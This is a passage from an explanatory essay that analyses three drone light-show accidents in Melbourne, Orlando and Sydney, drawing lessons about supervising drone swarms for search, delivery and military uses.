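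The software calculated the wind speed from the drones' tilt and motor speeds and displayed it in a corner of the pilot's screen, but it did not sound an alarm or flash when the wind passed the limit. Neither pilot knew about the display, which came with a software update they had not been formally trained on. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have stopped the show if they had noticed it. Unnoticed problems also caused most of the delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, although those operators knew where to look.

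The pilot was overloaded before any drone took off. A boat's mast stood in the way, so the pilot had to move the show, which required help from a colleague whom the pilot could not reach for eight minutes. The client wanted to know whether the show would go ahead, staff and visitors kept interrupting, and the pilot took on several of the copilot's jobs. The copilot, who was also the company's chief remote pilot, thought the wind was acceptable. The ATSB explains that when a senior person takes a junior role, the nominal leader may give too much weight to that person's opinion. Neither the regulator's approval nor the company's manuals required the two to train to work as a crew.

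The company's rules required two pilots and five ground staff for 500 drones, or one person for every 71, not counting the boat crews who kept the water clear. The RISE trial at Fort Campbell had one person for every 12 or 13 vehicles. The light show needed fewer people per drone because its drones didn't have to make decisions and were due back in ten minutes.

Supervisors accumulate flight hours much more slowly than their fleets do. The Melbourne pilot had flown this type of drone for about six hours, across 32 shows and tests. A ten-minute show with 500 drones adds 83 hours to the fleet's total. A company can therefore have many flight hours while its pilots have had very little practice with emergencies.

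After the accident, the company began using two approved pilots, testing the wind with single drones and shielding the crew from interruptions before launch. It also set points at which the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alarm, and the manufacturer was considering it. The alarm may well be the most useful of these changes, because it would work even when the pilot is busy.

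### A wrong centre point in Orlando

Drones collided in light wind at a holiday show by Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. The company, Sky Elements, had prepared 500 drones. About five did not accept their launch data, so the crew restarted the whole fleet shortly before the show and removed two drones that still had problems. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the rest did not rise in even layers. Several collided as they moved into their first picture, and one struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The show lost about 48 drones, including five that probably sank in the lake.

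The crew's main error was the position they entered for the show. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local station's account of the final findings, reports that the show's centre was about 5 metres from where it should have been, which led the software to assign drones to the wrong flight paths. The crew had also turned the show by about 7 degrees, which moved it about 18 metres closer to the audience. A turn of that size shifts a drone by about 18 metres if it is 150 metres from the centre of rotation.

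The geofence, a virtual boundary meant to contain the drones, was also wrong. Twelve days earlier the company had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting, so the boundary was looser than intended. The rotation also put it too close to the audience.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to centre the show over the launch site. It also found that the company had no formal process for a second person to check such settings. The missing check is the more important finding for larger groups, because anyone who enters coordinates will occasionally get them wrong, and one wrong entry can affect every drone in the show.

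This also matters for mission-level supervision, because a swarm can obey its limits perfectly and still endanger people if someone has drawn those limits in the wrong place. A second person, or a program that compares the planned area with the drones' measured positions on the ground, could catch the error before take-off.

The pilot let the show continue after drones started falling. Pausing it required several steps, and recalling the drones mid-picture could have made their paths cross. The remaining drones finished the show and landed safely. One good outcome doesn't prove that continuing was safer, but an operator who plans to rely on a stop command should know beforehand what every drone will do when it receives one.

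### Lost positions in Sydney

On 25 May 2026, a show of about 1,000 drones over Sydney's Cockle Bay lost 89. Six landed on boardwalks and a bridge, according to Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*. Nobody was hurt, but the festival cancelled its remaining drone shows. A festival spokesperson told SBS News that, as far as they knew, every drone had come down inside the area closed to the public.

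The operator, SkyMagic, blamed an unexpected change in radio frequency, which it said had made the drones' positions less accurate and caused some of them to start emergency landings. The ATSB investigation has yet to confirm this explanation. If it is correct, the emergency landings worked as designed, but many of the drones were over water.

| | Melbourne, 2023 | Orlando, 2024 | Sydney, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
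| Drones in the show | 500 | 498 | about 1,000 |
| Drones lost | 427 (85%) | about 48 (10%) | 89 (9%) |
| Cause | wind above the limit | wrong position and heading | radio trouble, according to the operator |
| What the drones shared | the same wind | settings from one crew | the same radio environment |

Melbourne and Orlando were common-cause failures, and Sydney very probably was too. Independent breakdowns could hardly explain such losses. If each of 500 drones had an independent 1% chance of failing, a show would lose five on average, and fewer than one show in 10,000 would lose more than 15.

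These three accidents suggest that a company with a few spare drones and a low breakdown rate has dealt with only the smaller part of the risk. They don't show how often light shows fail, because investigators examine only the shows that go wrong.

### Would a real swarm have done better?

Drones that adjust to one another would probably have collided less in Orlando. Flocking rules like those that kept 100 drones apart in the experiment by Balázs and colleagues could have steered two drones on crossing paths away from each other. But the drones would still have flown too close to the audience, because they would have used the same wrong position for the show.

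In Melbourne, the drones lacked the power to hold their position against the wind, so better coordination could not have helped them. Software could have helped earlier by keeping the group over the launch site once its own wind readings passed the limit. A program could do this without swarm autonomy if it were allowed to call off the mission.

If the operator's explanation is correct, Sydney is the most worrying case for swarms, because drones that avoid each other by exchanging positions need those positions to be accurate. A swarm drone with the same fault could lose its way and also send wrong information to its neighbours, whereas drones on preset paths don't need to react to each other.

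In all these shows, the audience's safety depended partly on keeping the area below the drones empty, which protects people even when drones fail and the supervisor doesn't notice. Rescuers can't clear a valley before searching it, because the people they most need to protect are somewhere inside. An army operating in a town can't clear the area first either.

Delivery fleets are a better model for swarms than light shows in one respect, because their drones have different destinations and leave at different times. Their supervisors have problems to solve throughout the day. But the drones mostly fly known routes and hardly depend on each other, so a delay to one parcel rarely creates work for another drone. A search swarm may have to change its whole plan when one drone finds something. A high ratio of drones to supervisors in delivery is therefore good evidence that one person could supervise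 many of the supply flights that Ukrainian units direct as a group, once software can also handle the final minutes of each flight. It is weaker evidence for a joint search or attack.

Peaceful deliveries, even a million of them, also provide almost no practice against deliberate interference, because no one is trying to stop the drones. Delivery companies can survey their radio coverage in advance, and the interference they meet is usually accidental. An enemy can disrupt the radio link or satellite positioning when doing so will cause the most harm, and can change tactics after seeing how the drones respond.

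Companies also choose when to fly. A delivery company can ground its drones when the wind rises, and its accident rate then covers only the weather it chose to fly in. A commander whose troops need supplies may have to launch despite the wind.
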